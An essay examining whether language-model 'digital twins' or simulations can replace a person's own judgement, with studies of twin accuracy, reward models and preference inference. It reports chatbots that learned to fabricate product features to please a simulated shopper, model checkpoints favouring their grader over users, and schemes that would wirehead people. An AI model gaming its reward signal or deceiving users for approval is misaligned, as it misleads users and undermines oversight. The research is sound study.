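# Whether a simulated output of a person can stand in for their real judgment about what they want

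## What does it mean to ask a simulation of a person instead of the person?

A simulated person is a model that answers questions as one particular person would. It could be a brain emulation, which is software that copies the workings of that person's brain, or a language model like those behind today's chatbots. A language model given one person's data for this purpose is usually called a digital twin. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get machines to act on what people want, are interested in simulated people because a model can answer at any hour and any number of times. The question of whether its answers can replace the person's own is older than the technology. Philosophers have asked what someone would want if they knew more and thought harder, and doctors and relatives often have to work out what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

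Nobody can write down everything they want. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described coding values directly into a machine as very challenging, with mistakes that could do serious harm. He also gave the usual response, which is to let the machine learn values as it develops, roughly as children do. But people have little time to teach it. A machine that runs a household's money, post and appointments settles hundreds of small matters a day. If it asks its owner about each one, the owner might as well do the work, but if it never asks, it has to guess. One way out is for the machine to put its questions to a model of the owner instead.

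People already do something like this when they imagine how someone else would react. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2023, gives the example of the essayist's friend, who collects ball-jointed dolls. The essayist has no interest in dolls but can spot one the friend would like by imagining her reaction to it. The essayist notes that people often get each other wrong, even though human brains are similar enough that a person can use their own to model someone else's. Language models have a very different architecture, but they can sometimes imitate people fairly well.

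### Copying the workings and copying the answers

A brain emulation would answer by running the same process as the person's brain. Most simulators made from language models have a looser connection to the person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write what a given chatbot user would have written next. A second language model, given the user's history, scored how hard it was to tell each attempt from the user's real words, and the simulator learned to raise that score. The procedure doesn't examine how the user came to write those words, so any internal process that produces convincing text earns the full reward.

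A simulation can match a person's answer without sharing their decision criteria, which are the considerations the person uses to reach a judgment and the weight they give each one. Suppose two women turn down the same job in another city, one because the pay is poor and the other because her mother is ill. If the salary doubled, the first would accept and the second would still refuse, but a model trained only on their original refusals couldn't predict this difference. A working emulation would reproduce the criteria as well as the answers, although identifying the criteria within it would be a separate problem.

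A person's own answer can also be a poor guide to what they want. Someone might sign up for a timeshare after a three-hour sales talk and cancel a few days later. Their reflective judgment is the one they would reach after more time, information and thought, and would then stand by. In this case, it is presumably the decision to cancel. A simulator could correctly predict that they would sign and still misrepresent their reflective judgment.

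### A poll of models

In September 2012 a LessWrong user proposed to fix a machine's goals entirely by putting questions to simulated people. Dolores, in *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, had been reading about "friendly AI", then a common term for a machine whose goals are good for people. Designers pictured those goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the machine can seek the outcome with the highest number. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* it appears as a function that "encodes value for states of affairs". Extracting one clean function from everything that humans value struck Dolores as enormously difficult and perhaps impossible. Dolores suggested asking instead:

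1. The machine works out which futures its available choices would lead to.
2. For each future, it models every person as they would be in that future.
3. It asks each model how satisfied it is with its life, on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, and adds up the answers over time.
4. It averages the totals across people.
5. It makes the choice that leads to the future with the highest average.

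If everyone lives equally long and answers steadily, the sum over time makes no difference to the ranking. Write $s_i(F)$ for the satisfaction that person $i$ reports in future $F$, on a scale from 0 to 10. With $n$ people, the machine then seeks the future that maximises

$$\bar{s}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(F).$$

Without the fixed scale, one person who reported a satisfaction of ten billion would outweigh everybody else, a case philosophers call the utility monster. Dolores compared the scheme to a vote in which each person has an equal and finite share to distribute. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an earlier, similar scheme in *SIAI CV critique*, though his machine would detect people's happiness instead of asking them about it. He recommended that the machine combine everyone's happiness into a single value, with heavy weight on the future.

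Dolores expected a world in which most people are happy with their lives and nobody gets wireheaded. Wireheading means producing satisfaction or a high score by direct stimulation or tampering, without the things the score stands for. A machine can wirehead itself by tampering with its own reward signal, and it could wirehead people with electrodes or drugs. We need only three invented people and two futures to test her expectation. In the first future, everyone carries on with their work and families and has ordinary setbacks. In the second, everyone lies in bed while a device keeps their brain at maximum contentment.

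| Person | Reported satisfaction, ordinary future | Reported satisfaction, wireheaded future |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, who runs a school | 8 | 10 |
| Ben, who farms | 6 | 10 |
| Carla, who composes | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 10 |

The machine chooses the beds. Its predictions are correct, since Ada under stimulation really would report a 10, so a more accurate simulation would change nothing. The fixed scale doesn't help either, because 10 is the maximum. No other future can score higher, and ordinary lives could tie only if everyone rated theirs a 10. Even if the machine stimulates only Ada and Ben and leaves Carla in misery at 2, the average is 7.33, which is still higher than the ordinary future's.

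One commenter on the thread wrote that, without a further safeguard, the machine would turn everyone into little cards reading "I am as happy as can be". Another imagined people in a protected vegetative state who responded to any stimulus by reporting that their happiness had reached the upper bound. Dolores's safeguard was to let a model of each person as they are today veto what that person becomes. The proposal then relies on a second model's answer to a second question instead of on the satisfaction score.

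The wording of the first question also causes a problem. In one reply in *Brief question about FAI approaches*, the machine asks people how satisfied they are relative to the average, in standard deviations. If that means the average within the future being considered, every future scores the same, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The comparison therefore needs a fixed average, such as today's, but then the future with the beds again scores highest.

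A satisfaction score also differs from a utility function. A commenter pointed out that a utility function represents what an agent prefers, not how happy the agent is. Ada may strongly prefer the ordinary future to the bed right up until the device is switched on, even though the model of her in the bed outputs a satisfaction score of 10. The poll collects only that score, so it doesn't capture her preference.

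Combining the rankings would raise a different difficulty, because preferences have no common unit. One commenter suggested rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, using $(u - u_{\min})/(u_{\max} - u_{\min})$. Another replied with a thought experiment about two people whose wishes are identical, except that the first also badly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. If both value an ice cream at 1 point and the best possible life at 10, and the first would add 90 points for the stars, then after rescaling the ice cream is worth 0.1 to the second person and 0.01 to the first. The first person loses nine-tenths of their say over ordinary matters because of a wish that nobody can grant. Real people's preferences may not fit a utility function at all. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that such functions suit the design of a machine,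 which ought to be predictable and stable, but suit people badly. However, these are problems with combining preferences, and they would affect a poll of the real Ada, Ben and Carla just as much.

### What the question leaves out

The most searching criticism in the thread came from a commenter who restated the scheme as a set of futures, a set of people, and a test that the machine applies to each simulated person to get a number. The commenter agreed that something like this could work, but objected that Dolores had put "a conceptually hard part of the problem in a black box" and then described the rest of the scheme. The test has to capture what matters, so it has to return a low number for a wireheaded Ada, and the proposal didn't explain how to design a test that does.

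Dolores replied that analysing the states of a mind is very hard and putting a question to a model is easy. She is right, and the poll does save some labour, because nobody has to write down that Ada cares about her school. But someone still has to choose the question. Asking "How satisfied are you?" presupposes that felt satisfaction is what is good for people, and the poll will apply that theory to everyone, including those who reject it.

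The same commenter then suggested that Dolores had replaced the question of what is best for people with the question of what they would choose. Dolores corrected this with the example of someone who wants to try heroin. The machine predicts that the person's reported satisfaction would fall steeply over the years, and it steps in to prevent that. The scheme therefore maximises people's expected reports of satisfaction and overrides choices that would lower them. Most people would be glad of that in the case of heroin, but the same rule would stop Carla from writing an opera if the work were likely to make her miserable for ten years.

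### Simulated approval as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, is similar to the poll. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how it works. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second language model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score well. This saves money because human comparisons are expensive and the reward model can supply further judgments without more of them.

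The experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used a reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices, as an artificial rater. It gives two responses the scores $R_1$ and $R_2$ and turns them into a probability of preferring the first:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of about 0.73. The program then draws a choice at random with those odds, so the artificial rater will sometimes pick the lower-scoring response. Other systems have a language model write the feedback instead of asking a human to make each comparison, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats as its own category. A reward model of this kind usually stands in for people in general. A high score means that most people would approve of a response, but Ada might not.

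In April 2022 a LessWrong user suggested that, because language models were getting better at abstract ideas, one might be enough to provide the utility function for a much more powerful machine. The model would be given a description of a possible world and asked whether a human would find it more beautiful than today's, and its answer would serve as the utility function. In the thread, *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, a commenter called james.lucassen made two objections. The first was that language models learn to predict text, not to simulate people, so one will "regurgitate the dominant theory of human values" even if it has somewhere picked up that humans value something else. For example, if most writing about retirement describes travel and leisure, the model will recommend them to a retired joiner, even if its training text also included letters from joiners who were happiest when they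 kept working.

Another commenter in *Fragility of value vs LLMs* thought that GPT-3, then a leading language model, already understood human values quite well, and posted some of its output as evidence. Asked whether you should upload your mind into a simulation of perfect bliss that would last until the heat death of the universe, the model gave two arguments against and one in favour. It concluded that you should not, because you would give up your individuality and your connection to the real world. On this point it did better than the satisfaction poll. But the prompt had described it as an "ethical question answering bot", and a model that had only learned the standard verdict from philosophy essays would have given the same answer, so we cannot learn from the output whether Ada would refuse, or why.

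A model's assumptions about people can become part of the training signal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users that hold a conversation with an assistant and privately rate each of its responses from 1 to 5. Logs of real conversations don't record what users privately thought, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, read the logs and write the missing thoughts and ratings. The simulators were trained on about 239,000 sets of these. On 909 other conversations that real people had rated, the simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ones, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Simulators that had only been instructed to act like users scored 0.24 to 0.34. Simulated ratings can apparently improve an assistant even when they don't agree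 closely with people's own. An assistant trained to maximise them went from meeting 29 per cent of the requirements on a separate set of tasks to meeting 41 per cent, as marked by another language model.

The second objection from james.lucassen was that even a perfect simulation of human approval would be a bad target, because a machine can win approval by deception or wireheading. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced a small example of this in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see a product's features for themselves, with a large language model playing the shopper and comparing the conversations. They scored the advice's real value as −1 if the shopper bought something that failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable one. As training went on, the simulated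 shopper's satisfaction rose while the real value fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make things up. When asked for a television with 8K resolution, it claimed that two of the products had it when none did.

The researchers then brought in 200 real people. Those who used a chatbot trained on immediate approval rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average straight after deciding whether to buy. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate, which the researchers measured by product returns, was 0.64. The researchers had trained a second chatbot on feedback that the simulated shopper gave only after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Its average rating was 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 0.23.

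Real shoppers made the same mistake as the simulated shopper. They liked the misleading chatbot about as much as the better one, so a more accurate simulation of their first reaction would presumably have rewarded the same false claims. Asking at a different time improved the test without making the simulation more accurate.

### Four tests for a stand-in

Whether a model can replace a person is several questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose Ada is at sea and out of contact when someone offers to buy her late father's house. The offer expires tonight. The machine that manages her affairs queries its model of her, which predicts that she would refuse.

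One test of a simulation of Ada is whether it gives the same answer she would. This is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask the model and the person the same questions and count the matches. A second test is whether the answer rests on her criteria. Suppose the model refuses an offer on a house because the price is low, while Ada would refuse because her brother lives there. Their answers match now, but if a higher offer came next week, the model would accept it and Ada would still refuse.

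Another test is whether Ada would endorse the answer on reflection. She might refuse to sell tonight out of grief and, a year later, with the repair bills in front of her, wish that she had sold. This test could therefore favour a model that contradicted her first answer over one that matched it. The result also depends on how much extra knowledge, calm and time we imagine her having. Philosophers call this imagined improvement idealisation.

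The last test is whether the model's output can count as the person's own decision. Suppose the model correctly predicts that Ada would refuse the buyer's offer, and why, and that she would stand by her answer and her reasons for the rest of her life. She still has not refused the offer, because she has not heard of it. If the model turns the buyer away, whether that counts as Ada's refusal may depend on things other than accuracy, such as whether she ever gave the model permission to answer for her.

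## How accurately can present models answer as a particular person?

Researchers who compared digital twins' answers with those of the real people have reported scores of 85 and 88 per cent. But these scores are ratios, and a method that uses no information about the individual can reach most of each score.

### Building a digital twin

Researchers usually get a language model to answer as a particular person by putting a record of that person in the prompt, such as an interview transcript or survey questions with the person's answers, and instructing the model to answer the next question as that person would. This doesn't change the model itself, so the same model can answer as Ada in one request and as Ben in the next. The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's internal weights.

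Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers then asked each twin survey questions whose answers were not in its prompt.

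A transcript contains the answer to only about one in ten of these questions, but it gives some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Much of the interview seems unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

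The same team also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, so that it could learn which histories go with which answers. They then gave it the record of someone who wasn't in the training data, rather than training a separate model on each person.

### Accuracy relative to the person's own consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers. When Park's participants took the survey again two weeks later, they chose the same option 79.5 per cent of the time. This test-retest accuracy is a practical ceiling for a twin, which can hardly match an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. Researchers therefore often report a ratio:

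$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's accuracy}}{\text{test-retest accuracy}}$$

In the original 2024 version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the participants' simulated twins had a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, which is not the share of answers they got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which discusses how to test copies of a personality, gives the corresponding figure as about 70 per cent for twins given only demographic facts. It also notes that the comparison covers recorded answers, and that nobody who knew the participants well judged the twins.

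In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the work using Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. Given only demographic facts, it matched the participant's own answer 60.4 per cent of the time. Given the interview and the rest of the survey, it reached 72.8 per cent, and the fine-tuned Qwen model reached 75.2. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92 per cent.

However, the researchers also tried giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question. That was right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is a relative accuracy of 75 per cent without any information about the individual. It makes more sense to measure the twins from there. On that scale, Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey covered about two-thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. The twins had clearly picked up something about the individuals.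 (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.)

The extra data didn't help predict choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most. A two-hour interview may show how someone describes themselves without showing what they do when generosity costs them money, and a machine managing Ada's affairs would have to predict both.

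### A public test with 2,058 people

Outsiders can't inspect Park's interviews, for privacy reasons. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public data set for making twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions in four sessions, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. They made each twin by putting a person's answers in a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, then had it predict what that person did in 17 tasks. Sixteen were well-known experiments on judgement and one was about prices. The last session repeated the tasks to measure people's test-retest accuracy.

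The twins scored 71.72 per cent and the participants 81.72 per cent, so relative accuracy was about 88 per cent. Random answers scored 59.17 per cent, a relative accuracy of 72 per cent, because the scoring gives partial credit for near misses and a guess between two options is right half the time. The researchers tried about a dozen other ways of building the twins, including longer reasoning, summaries and preliminary fine-tuning, and got similar results.

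Some of the misses behind that average were large. One task asked whether participants would accept a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of death to avoid a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it. About 45 per cent of participants refused, against 4 per cent of the twins. Roughly four in ten participants, at a minimum, therefore had a twin that accepted the vaccine they had refused. If the twins had consented for them, the twins' accuracy across all 17 tasks would have been little comfort. In another task, about 45 per cent of participants supported more deportations, while 74.1 per cent of the twins opposed them.

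### The Columbia mega-study

In the largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University invited the same participants back for 19 new studies and gave their twins identical questions. The team preregistered the studies, publishing its plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share a piece of misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of its person's earlier answers.

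For the 161 outcomes with a fixed range, the researchers calculated

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute deviation}}{\text{range}},$$

where the mean absolute deviation is the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's. If Ada answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the distance is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

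| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference between the top two accuracies is small enough to be chance. A twin given hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and spending did not predict their new answers measurably more accurately than one given facts such as age, income and religion. The full record did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.20, which the researchers compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

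Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was 0.252 of the range away from its own person's answer, 0.175 away from the answer of a model with no personal data, and 0.132 away from the answer of a model given only the demographic facts. The researchers call this closeness to the demographic answer stereotyping. If Ada disagrees with most women of her age and education about something, her twin will often miss it.

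The twins also showed representation bias, meaning they matched some groups better than others. They did best for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Their answers also showed ideological biases, with more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the participants' answers showed.

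The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. When a question had a correct answer, the twins tended to give it, even when people often didn't. They sometimes reproduced a human bias, but perhaps only because the model's training data described it. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option is preselected, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

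### Whether stronger models fix this

The team repeated the tests with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. The personal data may explain some of the difficulty. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome on other participants' answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation stayed below 0.29.

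The results with Opus 5.5 look better. Park and colleagues found that their twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64 per cent of the time. Twins given only demographic facts had agreed with the real person less often (61 per cent) than with that simulation (75 per cent). So at least on this survey, a strong model with rich data can avoid the first of the five distortions.

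The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between the two teams. Park's twins filled in missing answers from a survey using the rest of that survey, a task the researchers themselves describe as "like predicting like". The mega-study's questions covered subjects that the earlier questions often hadn't touched. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar contrast in opinion polls. Their simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and more data didn't help. They published this through Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in real respondents.

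Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six other models, most of them newer, on the 17 tasks from *Twin-2K-500*. Overall accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that human participants showed in the judgement experiments, while the other five models each reproduced between 5 and 7. For the vaccine task, the paper reports refusal rates for five of the models, ranging from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent, still far below the human rate of 45 per cent.

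### Two meanings of correlation

Correlations between people and their twins are high in some of these papers and near zero in others, often because the researchers calculated different things. In the invented example below, each cell gives a person's answer on a scale from 0 to 10, followed by their twin's.

| Question | Ada / twin | Ben / twin | Carla / twin | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
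| How important is keeping a promise? | 9 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 8 | 0 |
| How much do you enjoy parties? | 4 / 5 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 0 |
| How willing are you to lie to get a job? | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | |

Down each column, the twin's answers follow much the same order as the person's. Ada values promises far more than parties, for example, and so does her twin. A model can get this right without knowing anything about Ada, because nearly everyone answers in roughly that order. The twins fail to show how people differ from one another, which can be seen by reading along a row. Carla enjoys parties the most of the three, yet her twin gives the same answer as Ada's. These twins still score 0.91 on the accuracy formula, so the score doesn't reveal the problem.

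The mega-study's 0.20 is an average of correlations calculated across people. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team reported much higher correlations in 2024 because they calculated them within each person's answers. Zhang and Ma calculated both. Correlations within a person's answers were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Park's revised personality results probably have the same explanation. Twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' traits, even though their average error was as large as if they had given everyone the sample average.

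Which correlation matters depends on how the model will be used. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people. A machine acting for Ada has to rank options for her alone, so it needs the correlation across options. However, a model of people in general could achieve much of that correlation, and the correlation across people shows whether a model of Ada in particular adds anything.

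### Household records and life stories

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report correlations across people about three times the mega-study's. They gave three freely downloadable models up to 766 answers from each of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. The models then predicted each participant's answers to 183 other questions. The best combination of model and method reached an accuracy of 0.788, and another reached a correlation of 0.590. Providing all the personal data raised one model's accuracy from about 0.65 to 0.762, whereas personal data raised accuracy by only 0.014 in the mega-study.

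The researchers think that the German survey contains more information about what sets people apart. The task was also easier because they drew the 183 test questions at random from the same survey, so a twin asked about someone's home had around 110 other answers about their housing and household to go on. Only about seven of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most of the rest were about things like employment, migration, income and housing. The result is good evidence that a model can fill gaps in the record of someone's circumstances, but weaker evidence that it could tell what Ada would think of an offer for her father's house.

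Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to that kind of judgement in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote short accounts of complete lives, with details of work, family, income and death, and showed them in pairs to about 3,000 Americans, asking, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Because people chose each story about equally often, the correlation between choices is the share of cases in which two choices agree minus the share in which they differ.

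When two people saw the same pair, their choices had a correlation of 0.22, so they agreed 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with a person's, or 0.36 (about 68 per cent agreement) when the model reasoned before choosing. The model therefore predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, their new choices had a correlation of 0.49 with their first ones.

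The model has an advantage here because people's choices are noisy. Suppose someone picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows a stable preference. When they repeat a choice, the two answers are related only if both follow that preference, so the test-retest correlation is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. A correlation of 0.49 gives $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which means people behaved as if three choices in ten were random. After allowing for this noise, the researchers estimated that in an average pair of lives, 80 per cent of people really preferred the same one, and that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

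That leaves one person in five who prefers the other life. Telling the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children made no meaningful difference, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to matters such as money, work and risk. The researchers say their experiment can't establish whether the model can reveal a specific individual's preferences. GPT-5.4 was a good stand-in for the typical American, but if Ada wanted the less popular life, it would usually have chosen the wrong one for her.

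### Choosing the option with the highest simulated score

A twin that is accurate on average can still be a poor guide for a machine that searches for the best option. Suppose the machine has 1,000 possible plans for Ada's next year. It asks her twin to score each one and carries out the plan with the highest score. Let $S$ be a plan's simulated score and $T$ its true score, the one that Ada would give it, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan. Assume that $S$ and $T$ are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. This number is a stipulation, not a finding. For a plan with a simulated score of $s$, the expected true score is then

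$$E[T \mid S = s] = \rho s.$$

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen plan therefore has a simulated score of about 3.2 and a true score of about $0.8 \times 3.2 = 2.6$. The winning plan usually comes first partly because Ada would like it and partly because the twin has overrated it, even though the twin doesn't overrate plans in general.

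The mega-study's correlation of 0.20 can't replace the 0.8 here because it compares different people's answers to one question, while $\rho$ compares different plans for one person. In the table of invented answers, the correlation across people was 0 for every question, but Ada's correlation across questions was 0.96.

With normally distributed errors, the machine still does well. A plan at 2.6 is far better than average, and searching through more plans would find a better one. The result is much worse if the twin also makes rare, large errors. Suppose it gives one plan in 1,000, at random, a score of 10 regardless of what Ada would think. The overall correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, and checking 100 random plans with Ada would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no such error. But the search picks one of these plans whenever it includes any, and on average that plan is no better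 than one picked at random.

| Plans searched | Simulated score of winner, normal errors | True score of winner, normal errors | True score of winner, one plan in 1,000 misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 plans there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is misread, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Past some point, a more thorough search makes Ada worse off, even though the twin's average accuracy hasn't changed. Real twins make large errors, as the vaccine task showed, and those errors cluster in particular subjects instead of occurring at random.

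Training a machine against a twin's scores is also a search, and it can find the twin's mistakes. The shopping chatbots that learned to make up product features had found the mistakes of a simulated shopper. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. If Ada's twin were the grader, a machine might likewise learn to do what the twin scores highly where the twin and Ada disagree.

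## Would a perfect predictor of someone's answers reveal what they decide by?

Suppose better models and data removed every error, so that Ada's twin answered each question exactly as she would. Varying the questions would then show which considerations change her answers, and by how much, but not which of them she counts as reasons and which merely mislead her. A machine would need that distinction to help her do anything better than she would have done it herself.

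### Asking the model or opening it

In the LessWrong thread about polling simulated people, a commenter asked Dolores why the machine should treat its model of a person as a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs. The machine built the model and is running it, so it presumably knows the mechanisms that make the simulated person reject wireheading. The commenter suggested applying those mechanisms directly to each possible future, which seemed easier than simulating a person's experience of that future, predicting what they would say about it and scoring the reply.

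Dolores replied that a machine can have a working model without understanding it. Neural networks can match other systems' outputs very well, but their programmers usually can't explain why a network produced a particular output. A machine could predict that Ada's model will answer "I don't want to be wireheaded" without understanding her reasoning, so Dolores preferred asking over extracting.

The commenter conceded that if nobody can analyse the mechanisms, running the model is the best option left. Dolores conceded that extraction would be better if it were possible, if only because it would need less computing. She proposed starting with questions and switching to direct analysis later. Neither doubted that Ada has a way of evaluating futures that a clever enough machine could find.

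### Seven evenings in ten

Suppose Ada eats with colleagues every evening and declines dessert on seven evenings in ten. Her twin reproduces this pattern exactly. At least three explanations fit:

- **Lapses.** Ada wants to be healthy, but on three evenings in ten her resolve fails.
- **Embarrassment.** Ada wants dessert, but on seven evenings in ten she feels that her colleagues are watching what she eats.
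- **Noise.** Ada cares about both health and pleasure, leans towards health, and chooses somewhat erratically.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of erratic choice that machine-learning researchers use most often, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the choice's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With two options, this gives

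$$\beta\,(U_{\text{decline}} - U_{\text{accept}}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

Each explanation calls for different help. If Ada lapses, the machine should keep dessert off the table. If she feels watched, it should have some sent to her room. If she is weighing two things she cares about, it should probably leave the choice to her, or look for a dessert that is better for her. A machine that mistakes embarrassment for lapses will take away the three desserts in ten that she managed to enjoy.

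*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that a record of a person may not be enough to determine what they want. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of a person, but the person wants different things in each. A method that uses only the record must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action for one world with probability $q$, it picks the right action for the other with probability at most $1 - q$, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't change this, which is a problem for any digital twin whose makers rely on records of ordinary life.

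The proof no longer applies if Ada reliably states her preference or if the machine can try a new situation. Suppose that Ada lapses only when dessert is in front of her, that she feels embarrassed only in company, and that noise is the same in every situation. The table gives the number of evenings in ten on which she would decline.

| Situation | Lapses | Embarrassment | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
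| Eating with colleagues | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Eating alone | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Eating alone, with a binding order placed the day before | 10 | 0 | 7 |

An explanation that fits someone's past choices perfectly can also fail in new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to explain anyone's behaviour by giving each action a score equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For Ada, declining scores $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ and accepting scores $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$, a difference of 0.85 again. But these scores combine what she likes with what she expects to happen afterwards. If Ada had been declining dessert for her health and a cook invented one with no effect on health, she would presumably accept it more often, but the trivial scores would still predict that she declines seven times in ten.

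With a perfect twin, the machine could run all of these experiments without troubling Ada. It would then know her whole policy, meaning what she would do or say in every situation.

### What a complete policy leaves open

Suppose the experiments come out at 7, 7 and 10. At least two explanations fit these results. Ada apparently wants to be healthy and sometimes lapses, but she may instead want dessert every evening and be stopped by guilt on seven evenings at the table and every time she orders in advance. If the machine asked her, she might say that she wants to be healthy, but a person with that kind of guilt would say so too. The table separated the explanations only because each came with an assumption about when Ada does what she really wants.

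Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the difficulty is. They assumed that the machine already knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, as well as the environment in which the person acts. It explains the policy with two parts. A reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if

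$$p(R) = \pi.$$

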